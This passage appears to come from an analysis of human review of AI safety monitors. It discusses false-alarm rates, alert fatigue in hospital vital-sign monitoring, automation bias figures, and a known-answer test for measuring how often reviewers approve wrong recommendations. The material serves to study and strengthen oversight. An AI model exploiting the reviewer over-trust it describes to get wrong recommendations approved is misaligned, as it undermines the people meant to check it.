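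*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that people may do worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid is less than 70% to 75% reliable. This threshold is easy to misapply to monitors if reliability means the share of all verdicts that are correct. When a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, a monitor with SelfChecker's average detection and false-alarm rates is 97.6% reliable by that measure, even though 77% of its alarms are false.

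Hospitals have the most practical experience with this problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and similar signs, found 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched alarms off. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and the devices don't monitor neural networks, but the staff have the same task as anyone who has to respond to a monitor. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, clinicians described clicking alerts away automatically because they assumed they already knew what was in them.

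People can also trust a system too much, which matters if a person has to approve each of the monitor's recommendations. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants used an aid that was right 87% of the time, and they agreed with it on 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed 68% of an aid's wrong advice, and 85% in an earlier version of the experiment.

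If reviewers accept recommendations that often, requiring their approval would prevent only about 15% to 30% of wrong overrides. A builder can measure the actual share by mixing in cases with known answers, including correct classifications that the monitor recommends replacing, and counting how many wrong recommendations the reviewers approve. The builder can use the same test to count how many justified alarms they dismiss.
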